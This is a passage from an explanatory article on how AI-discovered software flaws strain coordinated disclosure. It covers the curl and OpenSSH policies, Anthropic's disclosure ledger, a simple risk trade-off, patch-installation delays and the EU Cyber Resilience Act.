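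Anthropic could publish a table showing what share of the flaws reported each month were patched within 30, 60 and 90 days, so that readers wouldn't have to guess how quickly flaws are patched. Outsiders can't build this table from the ledger because Anthropic may reveal a finding sooner once it is patched, so quickly patched flaws are overrepresented among the revealed findings.

### The dispute over secrecy

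Coordinated disclosure relies on private reports staying private. Torvalds argued in May, in remarks quoted by Adventures in Nodeland, that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". If one person's model finds a bug, other people's models will find it too, so a private list hides the bug mainly from those who could help fix it.

Since 26 October, the curl project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, in its issue tracker, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. Stenberg says that over the last few years more than 90% of reports were quickly judged to be below high severity. He hopes that more people will share the work and catch incomplete fixes before a release, though he doesn't expect each report to take less work. Researchers already run their AI tools on every fix that curl announces, looking for similar mistakes nearby.

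Stenberg had proposed something similar before the surge in AI reports. His *Proposed SECURITY-PROCESS updates* (2023) suggested fixing minor flaws through ordinary public code changes without mentioning that they affected security. This concealment is much less useful now, because an attacker can have a model read every change and pick out the ones that look like security fixes. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* warns that models excel at turning a patch into a working exploit.

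InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an article by the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, who argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into an exploit. This ability is the best argument for keeping reports private. Attackers can learn where to look from a public report, as they can from a patch, and the report often includes an input that triggers the flaw. Even if many people could find the flaw on their own, far fewer will have done so by the day of the report.

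Even the name of a flawed product might help an attacker decide what to scan. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announced, about a week after each report, which product had a flaw and when the disclosure deadline would expire. Willis (2025) explains that the announcements were meant to give companies that build the product into their own time to prepare for the fix. Anthropic is more cautious and leaves the project's name out of its ledger until the disclosure window closes.

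The two sides disagree about how much publicity helps attackers and how much it speeds up repairs. Suppose that on any given day an attacker has a small chance a of obtaining a usable exploit for a secret flaw, and a larger chance b for a public one. If repairs take S days in secret and P days in public, openness lowers the risk roughly when:

b × P < a × S, or equivalently S ÷ P > b ÷ a

If publicity makes an attack three times as likely on any day, the project has to deliver the fix in less than a third of the time for publicity to reduce the total risk. Torvalds's argument implies that publicity barely raises the daily chance of an attack, while Madhavapeddy's implies that it raises it a lot. Maintainers see plenty of duplicate reports, which supports Torvalds, but those reports don't show how many other flaws only one person has found.

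Curl probably doesn't pass this test, because its fixes still reach most users with the next scheduled release. The project works on a flaw in public but sends the full record to the CVE database only on the release date, perhaps several weeks later. An attacker who follows the tracker can therefore read about the flaw before an administrator who relies on a scanner learns of it. Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit some flaws. The added risk is small for minor flaws, and it may well be worth accepting if exhausted maintainers would otherwise give up.

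This arrangement depends on nobody mistaking a serious flaw for a minor one. Stenberg says reporters almost never understate a problem, but models do so more often. Of the 438 findings on Anthropic's dashboard that Claude had rated medium or low, outside firms raised 38 (9%) to high or critical. If a reporter trusted a rating that was too low, a dangerous flaw could become public before any maintainer had read the report.

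OpenSSH's decision to release fixes more often avoids much of this dispute, because it shortens the time users are exposed whether or not the flaw is secret. If a project releases every eight weeks, a finished fix waits four weeks on average. Releasing every two weeks cuts the average wait to one week, but users then have four times as many updates to install.

Anthropic initially required Glasswing partners to keep their findings confidential, which critics said left smaller organisations exposed, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Since May, partners have been able to share findings with other companies, regulators, maintainers and the press, provided they follow responsible-disclosure norms, according to Babu (2026) in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*.

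### From release to installation

Most companies start work on a flaw when they see a public advisory. In Tuskira's spring snapshot, about 95% of the flaws Anthropic had reported had no advisory. Some advisories won't be published until the disclosure window closes. By November, numbering authorities had issued 230 CVE identifiers for Anthropic's findings, but only 95 of the records were public on the dashboard.

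Many scanners need a list of affected products before they can match a public record to a company's software. The US National Vulnerability Database now routinely adds such lists only to priority records. For the others, administrators depend on whatever the numbering authority supplied. Even at its 2025 pace, its fastest so far, the database could have handled only about 37,000 records by mid-November 2026, when VulnCheck's count of the year's records passed 100,000.

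Distributors then rebuild their packages, and companies test them because a patch can break things. A stricter length check might reject a long name that the badge program used to accept, and an update to one library may force updates to several others. Tuskira estimates that testing takes two to six weeks for ordinary software packages and longer for medical or other regulated systems. It estimates that the whole process, from private report to installed fix, takes three to five months. The steps it lists are real, but Tuskira built the total from estimates of the separate steps, and it sells tools for deciding which flaws to fix first.

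Shorter disclosure deadlines can make a flaw's details public before companies install the fix. If a maintainer patches a flaw on day 20, Anthropic's new policy allows full details on day 50, but Tuskira estimates that a typical company would install the fix on day 90 at the earliest. Project Zero argues that attackers can already work out the flaw from the patch on day 20, so withholding the details gives users a false sense of safety. This is probably true of skilled attackers, but a published explanation may still help less skilled ones.

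The number of fixes adds to the delay. Microsoft released nearly 1,100 in November. A single update usually contains many fixes, but administrators still have to decide which systems to update first. Spending five minutes on each fix would take about 92 hours, or more than two working weeks, and the next batch arrives after four or five weeks. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* (2026) that a company that patches monthly is now slower than disclosure.

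Instead of installing every patch faster, a company can work out which few machines are really exposed, patch those within days and leave the rest for the normal schedule, as in Tuskira's nginx example. This only works if the company knows what software it runs, including the libraries inside other products.

### What governments have done

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has the most specific new duties. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it, through a single EU platform. This applies to very few AI-found flaws. VulnCheck had seen attacks on only two of the 442 it traced to Anthropic. Even if the law had covered every flaw that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026, manufacturers would have had fewer than three a day to report. The rule should improve the evidence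 about attacks, but it doesn't give maintainers more time or money to fix the other flaws.

Financial regulators have focused on gathering information. The US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England are among those monitoring what Mythos finds, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. In May, Anthropic was preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, on flaws in the systems that banks and markets use.

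Babu reports that the Pentagon is also deploying Mythos to find and patch flaws across the US government, even as it hurries to stop relying on Anthropic.
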